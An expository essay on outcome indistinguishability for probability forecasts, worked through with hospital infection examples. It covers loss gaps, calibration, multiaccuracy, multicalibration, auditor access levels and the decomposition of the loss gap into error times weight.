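# Outcome indistinguishability: a predictor's loss on real labels and on labels drawn from its own probabilities

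## What are real labels, simulated labels and the loss gap?

Outcome indistinguishability is a criterion for judging probability forecasts. It comes from theoretical computer science, where Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Outcome Indistinguishability* as a way to make sense of numbers such as a patient's chance of surviving five years, which nobody can check by repeating the event. For each patient, we can generate an artificial outcome by tossing a coin that lands on "survives" with the forecast probability. The forecast meets the criterion when no test in a chosen class has a noticeably different average on the artificial outcomes than on the real ones. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, took the tests from decision making. They compared the loss on the real outcomes from decisions that follow the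 forecast with the loss from the same decisions on the artificial outcomes.

Hospitals have a practical interest in that comparison because many of them act on forecasts that somebody else built. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 US hospitals. About 70% used AI to predict how inpatients' health would develop. Of the hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from the company that supplies their electronic records, and 68% had models from other outside developers. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, an article on how to evaluate medical AI, cites a study of 2,425 US hospitals with predictive models, of which only 61% evaluated accuracy locally and 44% assessed bias. Buyers also have reason to be careful because, as Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) explain in *Calibrating Predictions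 to Decisions*, a seller trains one model under one cost function and supplies it to many hospitals whose treatments and costs differ.

Suppose a hospital buys forecasts of bloodstream infection. Blood cultures take days to grow, but doctors must decide about antibiotics on the first evening. The hospital wants to know the loss from those decisions before the culture results arrive.

### The predictor and the two kinds of label

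Let x be what the hospital knows about a patient that evening: age, temperature, blood pressure and earlier diagnoses. A predictor is a function p that gives each case x a probability p(x) that its label is 1. The real label y is the outcome that occurs. Here, y = 1 if the culture shows an infection and y = 0 if not. The true probability p*(x) is the chance of label 1 given x. If three in ten of all patients with exactly the record x have an infection, then p*(x) = 0.3.

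Nobody observes p*. The hospital sees only one label per patient, and when records are detailed, hardly any two patients share the same x, so it cannot estimate p*(x) by counting outcomes among patients with the same x.

The simulated label ỹ equals 1 with probability p(x) and 0 otherwise. For a patient with a forecast of 0.3, we could draw it by rolling a ten-sided die and writing down 1 if it shows one, two or three. Replacing every real label this way, while keeping the patients, their records and the forecasts the same, produces a data set called the simulated world. If p equaled the true probability p* everywhere, the simulated and real worlds would follow the same probabilities, and no amount of data could distinguish them.

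The setting assumes that the decision does not change the label, so the example uses a culture that the hospital takes before treatment starts. Gopalan and colleagues point to an extension for the harder case in which predictions influence outcomes.

### Losses and best responses

A loss ℓ(y, a) measures how bad action a is when the label is y. For example, the loss could be 1 for giving antibiotics to an uninfected patient (because of side effects and drug resistance), 9 for withholding them from an infected patient, and 0 for either correct decision.

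If the probability of infection is v, the expected loss of an action is

ℓ(v, a) = v · ℓ(1, a) + (1 − v) · ℓ(0, a).

If the true probability is v, the expected loss is 1 − v for antibiotics and 9v for waiting, so antibiotics have the lower expected loss when v is above 0.1. The best response to a forecast v, written k(v), is the action with the lowest expected loss if v were the true probability. Here k(0.3) is "antibiotics" and k(0.05) is "wait". Each loss has its own k. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, get the same threshold for taking an umbrella, with a loss of 0.1 for carrying one on a dry day and 0.9 for getting wet.

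For some losses the action is a number. The squared loss is (y − a)². The log loss is −log a when y = 1 and −log(1 − a) when y = 0, so a confident wrong answer has a large loss. The absolute loss is |y − a|. The best response to v is v itself under the squared and log losses, but under the absolute loss it is whichever of 0 and 1 is closer to v.

That difference matters to anyone who pays a forecaster by results. A loss on stated probabilities is proper if, when the true probability is v, no stated number q has a lower expected loss than v:

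ℓ(v, v) ≤ ℓ(v, q) for every q.

The squared loss is proper because its expected value is v(1 − v) + (v − q)², which is smallest at q = v. The absolute loss is not proper because, when v = 0.7, predicting 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42, while predicting 1 has an expected loss of 0.30. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a penalty that weather forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest. They credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general property in 1956.

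Any loss can be turned into a proper one, so a proof about proper losses also covers treatment decisions. The new loss for a stated probability q is the original loss of the best response to q. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) takes this construction from earlier work. In the hospital's case, forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7 then have the same loss, because both lead to antibiotics. Stating the honest probability never gives a higher expected loss than stating another number, but the two losses are often equal.

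### The loss gap

The loss gap is the average loss on real labels minus the average loss on simulated labels, for the same actions. With E[…] for the average over cases, and with best responses as the actions,

loss gap = E[ℓ(y, k(p(x)))] − E[ℓ(ỹ, k(p(x)))].

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients, and the purchased predictor forecasts 0.30 for 200 of them and 0.05 for the other 800.

| Forecast | Patients | Best response | Infections, simulated (expected) | Infections, real | Loss, simulated | Loss, real |
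|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 200 | antibiotics | 60 | 60 | 140 | 140 |
| 0.05 | 800 | wait | 40 | 120 | 360 | 1,080 |
| All | 1,000 | | 100 | 180 | 500 | 1,220 |

The average loss is 0.50 per patient on simulated labels and 1.22 on real ones, so the gap is 0.72. The entire gap comes from the patients with a predicted probability of 0.05, 15% of whom had an infection.

The hospital can compute the simulated loss from the forecasts and its own table of costs. It doesn't need to draw any labels, because the expected loss for each patient is p(x) · ℓ(1, a) + (1 − p(x)) · ℓ(0, a), which it can average over the ward on the first evening. Under the squared loss, with the forecast itself as the action, this expression simplifies to p(x)(1 − p(x)), as Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) note in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, so a forecast of 0.3 has a simulated loss of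 0.21. The hospital can compute the real loss only after the culture results arrive. Zhao and colleagues observe that in most prediction tasks the labels come late or never, and give the example of a hospital that cannot follow up on all its patients. If the gap is small, a hospital can budget from the simulated loss without waiting for the real one.

A gap of zero means only that the losses on real and simulated labels are equal on average. Zhao and colleagues warn against reading it as a guarantee for any individual decision. They also distinguish it from another property decision makers want, that no other way of acting on the forecast would have had a lower loss.

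The definition also applies to actions that ignore the forecast. If the hospital gave antibiotics to all 1,000 patients, the loss would be 900 on simulated labels and 820 on real ones, a gap of −0.08 per patient. A negative gap means that the loss is lower on real labels than on simulated ones.

### Why best responses are optimal in the simulated world

In the simulated world, p is the true probability. This holds by construction and for any p at all, however bad, because p(x) is the chance with which each simulated label equals 1. Now fix a patient x. The best response k(p(x)) is by definition the action with the lowest expected loss when the chance of label 1 is p(x), and on simulated labels that is exactly the chance. No other action does better for this patient, so averaging over patients gives, for every rule c that chooses an action c(x) from the record,

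E[ℓ(ỹ, k(p(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(ỹ, c(x))].

The inequality holds for any loss that has a best response, and it requires no data or training. In the example, the loss on simulated labels is 500 for best responses and 900 for giving antibiotics either to everyone or to nobody.

The ranking can reverse on real labels. Here, best responses to the purchased forecast cost 1,220, while treating everyone costs 820. To prove their results about decisions, Gopalan and colleagues start from the inequality for simulated labels and bound how much each side can change when y replaces ỹ. If neither side changes much, best responses are still nearly as good as the rival rule on real labels.

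### Calibration and its stronger relatives

The loss gap depends on the error y − p(x) and on which cases the error is averaged over. Calibration, multiaccuracy, calibrated multiaccuracy and multicalibration each require certain averages of this error to be near zero. On simulated labels, all four hold exactly in expectation for any p, because p is the true probability of those labels. A violation on real labels therefore means that they are distributed differently from the simulated ones.

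Calibration requires that among cases with forecast v, a fraction v have label 1:

E[y | p(x) = v] = v.

The hospital's predictor is calibrated at 0.30, where 60 of 200 patients had an infection, but not at 0.05. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, E|E[y | p(x)] − p(x)|, which is the absolute gap between each forecast value and the outcome rate at that value, averaged over cases. Here the gap is 0.10 for the 80% of patients with a forecast of 0.05 and zero for the rest, so the error is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08.

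A calibrated forecast can be nearly useless. Of the 1,000 patients, 180 had an infection, so a forecast of 0.18 for everyone is perfectly calibrated. Gopalan and Hu note that the same is true of any predictor that always gives the overall average. Such a forecast can also do harm. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) consider mortgage forecasts for a community whose members are on average unlikely to repay. If every member receives the community's average, the forecast is calibrated on that community, but the members who would have repaid miss out on loans.

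Multiaccuracy looks at groups. Let C be a class of functions c(x), each of which marks a group by taking the value 1 inside it and 0 outside; more generally c can be any weighting with values between −1 and 1. A predictor is multiaccurate, up to a tolerance α, if

|E[c(x) · (y − p(x))]| ≤ α for every c in C.

Suppose 400 of the patients are over seventy and 120 of them have an infection, compared with 60 of the 600 younger patients. The flat forecast of 0.18 is too low by 0.12 for the older group, so the average defined above is 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.048. Forecasting 0.30 for the older patients and 0.10 for the younger ones brings it to zero for both groups. The condition gets stronger as C gets richer. In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) suggest, for example, using all groups that combine race, gender and two further features. They also point out that multiaccuracy for every conceivable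 test would require learning the labels exactly, which a small sample does not allow.

Multiaccuracy does not imply calibration. Suppose the predictor gives 0.1 to half of the older patients, 0.5 to the other half, and 0.1 to all the younger patients. If 30% of each older half and 10% of the younger patients have an infection, the average prediction matches the infection rate in both age groups. But of the 800 patients given 0.1, 120 have an infection, which is 15%.

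Calibrated multiaccuracy is the two conditions together, overall calibration and multiaccuracy for the class C:

E|E[y | p(x)] − p(x)| ≤ α, and |E[c(x) · (y − p(x))]| ≤ α for every c in C.

The following 400 patients, a fresh example with 100 in each cell, satisfy it with α = 0 for the two age groups.

| | Forecast 0.2 | Forecast 0.4 | Infections expected | Infections that occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
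| Older | 30 infected | 30 infected | 60 | 60 |
| Younger | 10 infected | 50 infected | 60 | 60 |
| Both | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 | 120 |

The forecast is calibrated (columns) and right on average for each age group (rows). But among older patients, the outcome occurs 30% of the time whether the forecast is 0.2 or 0.4.

Multicalibration rules this out by requiring calibration inside every group. The formula takes the multiaccuracy average separately at each forecast value, so that errors at 0.2 can no longer cancel errors at 0.4:

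E|E[c(x) · (y − p(x)) | p(x)]| ≤ α for every c in C.

For the older group in the table, the inner average is 0.05 at forecast 0.2 and −0.05 at forecast 0.4, so the multicalibration error is 0.05 even though the calibration and multiaccuracy errors are both zero. If C includes the group of all patients, as these papers generally assume, a multicalibrated predictor is also calibrated and multiaccurate. The table shows that a calibrated and multiaccurate predictor need not be multicalibrated. The best algorithms that Gopalan and colleagues compared needed far more computation for multicalibration than for calibrated multiaccuracy, which by their count needs little more than multiaccuracy alone.

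## What does outcome indistinguishability require?

### The probability of an event that happens once

If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, neither rain nor a dry day will show whether 30% was right. Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) gives examples with higher stakes. A program called Classification of Violence Risk might put a named person's chance of becoming violent within several months at between 20% and 32%, and its output can inform testimony in hearings on whether to commit somebody to psychiatric care. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid asks how we might interpret such numbers and measure their quality.

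One answer is to count outcomes among similar people. But *similar* is ambiguous, as *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains with a person called Alice. We can measure the average outcome in any large group, but Alice belongs to many groups, and their averages differ. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that it is a problem, arguing that a probability always depends on how we choose to describe the case. Counting still fails if we settle on one very detailed description, because each person is then nearly alone in their group, as with the hospital's detailed records.

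We could instead assume that every patient has a true probability p*(x) and treat group frequencies as averages of these. Dawid also takes this approach and finds that it gives essentially unique values, but only relative to a given body of information, and typically no one can compute them. We can't tell from outcomes whether chance plays any part. Perhaps each patient's survival is already settled, so that every p*(x) is 0 or 1, and we lack the information or computing power to see which.

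So Dwork and colleagues ask for something else: that nobody with limited computing power could refute the simulated world from the outcomes that occur.

### The definition

A test A takes a case and a label, perhaps with some information about the predictor, and outputs 0 or 1. Fix a class of tests and a tolerance ε > 0. A predictor p is outcome indistinguishable for that class if

|Pr[A(x, y; p) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ; p) = 1]| ≤ ε for every test A in the class.

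Pr is the probability over a randomly chosen case and its label. The quantity on the left is the test's advantage, which is how much more often it outputs 1 on one kind of label than on the other.

In the hospital with 1,000 patients, one test outputs 1 when a patient with a forecast of 0.05 has an infection. It outputs 1 for 120 patients on real labels and for an average of 40 on simulated labels, so its advantage is (120 − 40)/1,000 = 0.08. The purchased predictor therefore fails outcome indistinguishability if the class contains this test and ε is 0.05.

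Dwork and colleagues only require a test to output 1 equally often on real labels and on labels drawn from the predictor's probabilities. In the older literature on forecasting, a good forecaster should pass a test with high probability, but here an output of 1 doesn't mean that the predictor has passed. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a test that estimates the outcome rates of two groups and outputs 0 with probability equal to the difference. When the real rates differ widely, this test often outputs 0 on real labels, and it must do so just as often on labels drawn from a good predictor's probabilities.

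The class of tests determines how strict the definition is. Every predictor passes if the class is empty, and only predictors close to p* can pass if it contains one test for every possible set of patients. The interesting classes lie between these extremes and contain tests that someone could run. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026), for instance, uses the class of all probabilistic classifiers that an evaluator could train on data set aside for that purpose. Tests can also come from loss functions.

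The tests can use only what is in the record, so a predictor that passes today can fail new tests once the hospital adds a blood marker. Dwork and colleagues suggest resuming the corrections from the current predictor whenever this happens. They argue that the process can't go on for long, because every addition that exposes a large advantage also allows a large step toward p*.

### When 1/2 for everyone passes

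Dwork and colleagues illustrate the definition with an extreme case. Half the patients are certain to survive (p* = 1) and half are certain not to (p* = 0), but no efficient test can distinguish the two groups. They claim that a forecast of 1/2 for everyone is then as good a model as anyone with limited computing power can have.

To see why it passes, take any efficient test A. With real labels, A receives survivors with label 1 and non-survivors with label 0. With simulated labels, it receives all four combinations of patient and label equally often. A can have an advantage only if, for at least one of the labels, it outputs 1 at different rates for survivors and non-survivors. But then we could write that label on every file, run A, and use its output to guess which half the patient is in, which we assumed nobody can do. If these rates differ by at most δ for each label, then A's advantage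 is at most δ/2.

In cryptography, a pseudorandom function produces bits that anyone with the secret key can compute but that look like coin tosses to everyone else. If such a function of the record determined survival, 1/2 would be the best forecast for anyone without the key.

It would also be wrong by 0.5 for every patient. Its squared loss is 0.25 on both real and simulated labels, so the loss gap is zero, even though a person with the key could forecast with no loss. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that, by their results, one can learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection detects. *Defensive Generation* (2026) puts the motive more strongly, saying that a model that no computational process can tell from the truth is effectively the real data-generating process. This applies only to observers without the key, because an observer who had it could immediately tell the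 model from the truth.

A test that compared forecasts directly with the true probabilities p* would be too strict, and nobody could run it because p* is never observed. Suppose a test receives the real outcome along with either the true probability or the forecast, and outputs 0 with probability equal to the distance between that number and the outcome, and 1 otherwise. In the example, it would always output 1 for the true probabilities but only half the time for the forecast of 1/2. Dwork and colleagues prove that when p* is nearly always close to 0 or 1, any predictor that passes this single test must be close to p*.

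### The cryptographic ancestry

Cryptographers call two sources of data computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm outputs 1 noticeably more often on one than on the other. Commenting on the work of Dwork and colleagues, the computer scientist Oded Goldreich describes the basic version of outcome indistinguishability as a restriction of this notion to pairs of sources that share their first component, such as the same patients with outcomes from two different processes. The stronger versions extend the notion by also giving the test information about the predictor, and so about one of the two sources.

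The aim is also reversed. Usually we want something random, such as a long string of coin tosses, and substitute a simple deterministic procedure that fools efficient observers. Here the real process may be deterministic and very complicated, and we substitute a simple random one.

Cryptographers had already studied the basic version of outcome indistinguishability as leakage simulation. Given a long string X and a short piece of information Z that depends on it, the task is to find an efficient program that computes a convincing substitute for Z from X. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) notes that this is equivalent to outcome indistinguishability for tests that never see the forecasts. The tolerance ε is much smaller in cryptography, though. *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited* (2015) works through an example with ε = 2⁻⁶⁰, whereas a hospital might accept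 0.05. The computation required by the known constructions grows with 1/ε², which is 2¹²⁰ in the cryptographic example and 400 for the hospital.

### Four levels of access

The strength of the requirement also depends on what the tests may learn about the predictor, and Dwork and colleagues define four levels. They imagine a medical board auditing a program that forecasts five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with either real or simulated outcomes, and it must be unable to tell which kind it has.

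| Level | What the board may use | Matching condition | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | the file and the outcome | multiaccuracy | O(s/ε²) |
| Sample access | also the forecast for that patient | multicalibration | O(s/ε²) |
| Oracle access | also forecasts for any other patients it asks about | stronger than multicalibration | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code access | also the program itself | stronger still | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

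In the last column, s is the size of the tests, q is the number of queries a test may make, and d is the length of a patient's record in bits. The code-access entry is for tests whose size may grow as a fixed power of the length of the record and the program.

A real board would look at many files together, and small differences add up. Dwork and colleagues bound the effect by replacing real outcomes with simulated ones, one file at a time. If the whole batch of m files gives an advantage of ε, some single replacement must account for at least ε/m. So, at least with oracle access, a predictor that withstands tests on single files with tolerance 0.0001 also withstands tests on 1,000 files with tolerance 0.1.

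**No access and multiaccuracy.** Each group has a test that outputs 1 when the patient belongs to the group and the label is 1. The test's advantage is the multiaccuracy error for that group. With the flat forecast of 0.18, the test for patients over seventy outputs 1 for 120 of the 1,000 patients on real labels and for 72 on simulated labels, so its advantage is again 0.048.

Conversely, every test A defines two groups: the patients for whom A outputs 1 if the label is 1, and those for whom it outputs 1 if the label is 0. If the average forecast is right to within ε/2 in both groups, A's advantage is at most ε. Checking whether a patient is in either group takes no more computation than running A.

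**Sample access and multicalibration.** The tests can now also use the forecast. For the 400 patients whose forecasts were calibrated and multiaccurate but not multicalibrated, the test "older, and infected" outputs 1 for 60 patients, whether the labels are real or simulated. The test "older, forecast 0.2, and infected" outputs 1 for 30 patients on real labels and 20 on simulated ones, an advantage of 0.025. In general, such tests, one for each combination of group and forecast value, together enforce multicalibration.

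Dwork and colleagues give a starker example. Suppose every patient's true probability is 1/2, and a predictor assigns 0 or 1 at random. It is multiaccurate for any class of simple groups, since its forecasts average about 1/2 in each. But a board that sees the forecasts will notice that half of the patients forecast as certain to survive did not. Gopalan and Hu also consider tests that use the forecast and the label but not the patient's file. For these tests, indistinguishability with zero tolerance is the same as perfect calibration.

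The tolerance for outcome indistinguishability must be smaller than the multicalibration error it guarantees. Dwork and colleagues measure multicalibration error inside each combination of group and forecast value, so an error on a small set of patients counts in full, while a test's advantage shrinks with the size of the set. To guarantee a multicalibration error of at most α when the smallest group has a share γ of the patients and forecasts take m values, they need a tolerance of ε = α²γ/m. For α = 0.1, γ = 0.1 and m = 10, that is 0.0001. In the other direction, a multicalibration error of ε/4 is enough for tolerance ε.

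### How large must the predictor be?

Dwork and colleagues measure computation by treating tests and predictors as circuits, which are networks of logic gates, and counting the gates. If every test has at most s gates, then some predictor with O(s/ε²) gates, where O hides a constant factor, passes them all when the tests have no access or sample access to the predictor. The bound doesn't depend on how complicated p* is, so a predictor can be much simpler than p* and still pass.

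The bound comes from a procedure that starts by predicting 1/2 for everyone and corrects the forecasts whenever some test has an advantage above ε. Each correction lowers the average squared distance from p* by at least 3ε²/4. That distance is at most 0.25 at the start, so for ε = 0.1 there can be at most 33 corrections. Each adds two copies of a test and a little arithmetic, for a total of roughly 100·s gates.

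With oracle access, a test can query the predictor for q other forecasts, so a correction that contains the test must also contain a copy of the current predictor for each query. Each correction therefore multiplies the circuit's size by about 2q + 1. With ten queries and the same 33 corrections, the bound is about 10⁴⁴ · s gates, too many to build.

The code-access bound is worse again, but a predictor can fool tests much larger than itself. Dwork and Tankala's *Supersimulators* (2025) shows that for any deterministic truth on n-bit records, some predictor of size s fools every test of size up to s¹⁰⁰, with tolerance 0.1. This is surprising because several earlier arguments seemed to show that a predictor can fool only tests smaller than itself. The size s may depend on the truth in question, but it always lies between n and n to the power 10³⁰⁰. That upper bound is polynomial in n but far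 too large to be practical. The result has since been included in their *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025).

Dwork and colleagues give evidence that the blow-up is unavoidable for oracle access. Their argument assumes that counting the cliques of size k in a network of n members takes time that grows as n to a power proportional to k. A clique of size k is a set of k members who are all connected to each other.

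They build an artificial prediction task on this. Each case is a network and a size i, and its label is a yes-or-no fact computed from the number of cliques of size i. A test can check such a label with little computation if it may query the predictor about smaller cliques. Adding up the number of cliques of size i − 1 among each member's neighbours gives exactly i times the number of cliques of size i. For example, among four people who all know each other, each person's three acquaintances form 3 pairs, so the total is 12, which is 3 times the 4 triangles.

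The test for size i can use the predictor's own answers for size i − 1. Some of these answers may be wrong, so the test also queries the predictor on randomised versions of each network and combines the answers. A predictor that passes the test for the smallest size must be right about most cases of that size, so the test for the next size can use its answers, and so on up to k. A predictor that passes all the tests must therefore do almost as much computation as is needed to count cliques of size k, even though each test runs in about n³ time. The tolerance in this result is 1/(100k).

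They also prove a version from a milder assumption, that some problems solvable with a modest amount of memory have no fast algorithm, even a randomised one (BPP ≠ PSPACE). But in this version the true labels may take exponential time to compute, and the tolerance shrinks as the records get longer.

### Does the result show that auditors need query access?

Courts in the United States often use risk scores, and there is a political argument that auditors should be able to query the scoring program, instead of only receiving its past predictions. Dwork and colleagues call their hardness result "the first scientific grounds" for this argument, because an auditor who can query the program may run significantly stronger tests with the same computing budget.

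This is right as a claim about what is possible, given the assumption about cliques. For large enough k, some predictor that takes little compute passes every sample-access test of a given size but fails a query test of about the same size. An auditor who sees only past predictions would therefore approve a model that an auditor who can query it could refute.

I don't think the theorem carries over to courts and hospitals without a further premise. The query tests in the proof work because a known rule links the right answer for one case to the right answers for others, and auditors of infection forecasts have no such rule. The questions also have to depend on the file in front of the auditor. Dwork and colleagues prove that if an auditor must ask all the questions beforehand and keep only a short summary of the answers, there are sample-access tests of the same size that are just as powerful,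 though finding the right one without asking questions could still take far more data. So the theorem doesn't support an audit that runs a fixed list of invented patients through the program.

The clique example is also awkward because every computationally feasible predictor fails. The auditor's finding would be correct, but the auditor couldn't tell from it whether the vendor had been careless or had done as well as anybody could.

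There are better reasons to want query access than the one that depends on cliques. An auditor with query access can change one detail in a file, such as the patient's race, and see whether the forecast changes, without needing any outcomes. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least query access, partly because it lets auditors choose their own inputs and use one standard procedure on many different systems.

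Many auditors have less access than that. *Access Denied* (2025), which reviews audits of public-sector algorithms, found that auditors could most often observe only a sample of inputs and outputs, which is close to sample access. In one case they had neither the data behind the predictions nor any way to query the model. An audit of the tool that US immigration authorities use to classify detainees' risk relied on individual records obtained through court orders. Auditors in this position need forecasts and outcomes for the same people more than they need queries, because a multicalibration test requires both.

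## Why is the gap an average of error times a weight?

The hospital's loss gap was 0.72 per patient when doctors followed the purchased forecast and −0.08 when they treated everyone. The forecasts and infections were the same both times, so the difference must come from the actions, specifically from how much each action's loss depends on the label.

### Deriving the formula

A label is either 0 or 1, so a fixed action a has only two possible losses, ℓ(0, a) and ℓ(1, a). One line covers both:

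ℓ(y, a) = ℓ(0, a) + y · [ℓ(1, a) − ℓ(0, a)].

If y = 0, the second term vanishes, and if y = 1, the two copies of ℓ(0, a) cancel and leave ℓ(1, a). The quantity in square brackets is the discrete derivative of the loss, ∂ℓ(a), which is how much larger the loss from action a is when the label is 1 than when it is 0. In the hospital example, ∂ℓ(wait) = 9 − 0 = 9 and ∂ℓ(antibiotics) = 0 − 1 = −1.

The same line holds for the simulated label ỹ. Subtracting one from the other removes ℓ(0, a):

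ℓ(y, a) − ℓ(ỹ, a) = (y − ỹ) · ∂ℓ(a).

Now average over cases. For a patient with record x, the action a(x) is fixed and ỹ has the average p(x), so

loss gap = E[(y − p(x)) · ∂ℓ(a(x))].

Gopalan and colleagues prove that the gap is the average of the error times a weight, and they apply this both to best responses and to rules that ignore the forecast. The error is positive on average where the forecast is too low. The weight is w(x) = ∂ℓ(a(x)). In the hospital, the forecast was too low by 0.10 for the 80% of patients whom doctors left untreated, and each of these patients has weight 9, so the gap is 0.8 × 0.10 × 9 = 0.72. If the doctors treat everyone, every weight is −1 and the average error is 0.08, so the gap is −0.08.

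The derivation assumes that the action depends only on the record, or on the record and a coin toss. It fails for a doctor who has already seen the culture result, because that doctor treats two patients with the same record differently depending on their labels.

The formula applies to tests as well as losses. As Gopalan and Hu point out, any test that takes a forecast v and a label y has the form w(v) · y + u(v), again because the label has only two possible values. The term u(v) is the same in the real and simulated worlds, so the test's advantage is the absolute value of E[w(v)(y − v)]. A loss gap is therefore the signed advantage of the test that outputs the loss.

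### The weights of common losses

For squared loss, when the action is the forecast p, the weight is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p. For log loss it is −ln p + ln(1 − p) = ln((1 − p)/p). The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong guess of the label and 0 for a right one, so guessing 1 has weight −1 and guessing 0 has weight +1. The last row of the table is a treatment decision in which a missed case has a loss of 3 and a needless treatment has a loss of 1.

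| Loss | Weight | At forecast 0.2 | At forecast 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1 − 2p | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Log | ln((1 − p)/p) | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| 0-1 | +1 for guessing 0, −1 for guessing 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Missed case 3, needless treatment 1 | +3 for waiting, −1 for treating | 3 | −1 |

The treatment row depends on the predicted probability at which doctors start to treat. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, give the general cut-off for medical decisions as the extra loss from a needless treatment, divided by the sum of that loss and the extra loss from a missed case. Here the cut-off is 1/(1 + 3) = 1/4, so a doctor treats at 0.8 and waits at 0.2.

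A weight depends on the action as well as the loss. Absolute loss and squared loss have the same discrete derivative, 1 − 2a for an action a between 0 and 1. But the best response under absolute loss rounds the forecast to 0 or 1, so the weights are always +1 or −1, as for 0-1 loss.

For squared loss, the weight is never larger than 1 in absolute value, but for log loss it grows without limit as the forecast approaches 0. At a forecast of 0.001, the log-loss weight is 6.9.

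### Average error and covariance

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. Since y has the average p*(x) among cases with record x, the formula becomes

loss gap = Cov(p* − p, w) + E[p* − p] · E[w].

The product of averages is how far the forecasts are too low or too high overall, multiplied by how much the loss depends on the label on average. The covariance measures whether the forecasts are too low especially where the weight is high. Either can be zero while the other is large.

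In the hospital, the average error is 0.08 and the average weight is 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 1 = 7, so their product is 0.56. The remaining 0.16 of the gap is the covariance between error and weight. It is positive because the forecasts were too low exactly for the patients doctors left untreated.

Adding a cost that no decision can change affects only one of the two parts. Suppose every infected patient costs the hospital an extra 5 for a longer stay, whether or not they got antibiotics on the first evening. Both weights rise by 5, but the best responses stay the same because the extra cost is the same for both actions. The covariance stays at 0.16, since adding a constant to the weight doesn't affect it, but the total gap rises by 5 × 0.08 = 0.40, to 1.12. The larger gap is right for a budget, because the hospital has more infected patients than the forecast implied. However, two hospitals making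 identical decisions from identical forecasts can have different gaps if a longer stay costs them different amounts.

For squared loss the covariance part has a simple form:

Cov(p* − p, 1 − 2p) = 2 · [Var(p) − Cov(p, p*)].

It is positive when the forecasts vary more than the true probabilities justify, and negative when they vary too little. The two terms in the bracket also appear in an older decomposition of the average squared loss, or Brier score. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) gives it as the variance of the forecasts, plus the variance of the outcomes, minus twice their covariance, plus the squared difference between the average forecast and the average outcome. Yates observed that a forecaster can reduce the variance of the forecasts to zero only by always giving the same number, which also makes their covariance with the outcomes zero. Similarly,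 for any loss, if the action depends only on the forecast, a constant forecast removes the covariance part of the gap and leaves only the average error.

### Two forecasters with the same numbers

Anna and Ben forecast infections at different clinics. Each clinic has two equally common types of patient, and both forecasters give one type a 0.8 probability of infection and the other 0.2. The true probabilities for these types are, respectively, 0.6 and 0.4 at Anna's clinic and 0.6 and 0 at Ben's.

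Anna's forecasts are too high by 0.2 for one type and too low by 0.2 for the other, so her average error is 0. Under squared loss the weights are −0.6 and 0.6, and the products of error and weight are (−0.2)(−0.6) = 0.12 and (0.2)(0.6) = 0.12. Her gap is therefore 0.12, all of it from the covariance between error and weight. Computing the losses directly gives the same gap. On each type, her expected loss under her own forecast is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and her real loss is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28.

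Ben's forecasts are too high by 0.2 for everybody. The products of error and weight are (−0.2)(−0.6) = +0.12 and (−0.2)(0.6) = −0.12, which cancel, so his gap is 0. His real loss is 0.04 on low-risk patients and 0.28 on the others, an average of 0.16, which equals his expected loss. For every fifty low-risk patients at the clinic, he predicted ten infections and there were none. Someone who compared only the expected and real loss would still conclude that Ben was the better of the two forecasters.

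| Loss | Anna's gap | Ben's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.12 | 0 |
| Log | 0.28 | 0 |
| 0-1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Missed case 3, needless treatment 1 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

Ben's error produces no gap under squared loss, log loss or 0-1 loss, because all three treat the two labels alike. Their weights at 0.8 and 0.2 are equal and opposite, so an error that is the same for both types cancels. The treatment costs are unequal, so the weights are −1 and +3, the products are +0.2 and −0.6, and the gap is −0.2. Ben's forecasts imply a loss of 0.4 per patient, but the real loss is 0.2, so a clinic that budgeted from them would set aside twice what it needed. The covariance is still zero because his error is the same for both types, so the whole gap is his average error of −0.2 times the average weight of 1.

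### How large can the gap be?

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes:

|loss gap| ≤ √E[(p* − p)²] · √E[w²].

A cruder bound uses the largest weight:

|loss gap| ≤ max |w| · E|p* − p|.

A hospital can't calculate either right-hand side, because both contain p*. But if the action depends only on the forecast, we can average the errors at each forecast value before taking absolute values. The second bound then becomes the largest weight times the expected calibration error, as Gopalan and colleagues prove. For the hospital this is 9 × 0.08 = 0.72, which equals the gap because every error has the same sign and is multiplied by the largest weight. Anna and Ben both have an expected calibration error of 0.2, so under squared loss their gaps can be at most 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Anna's gap reaches this bound, and Ben's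 is 0.

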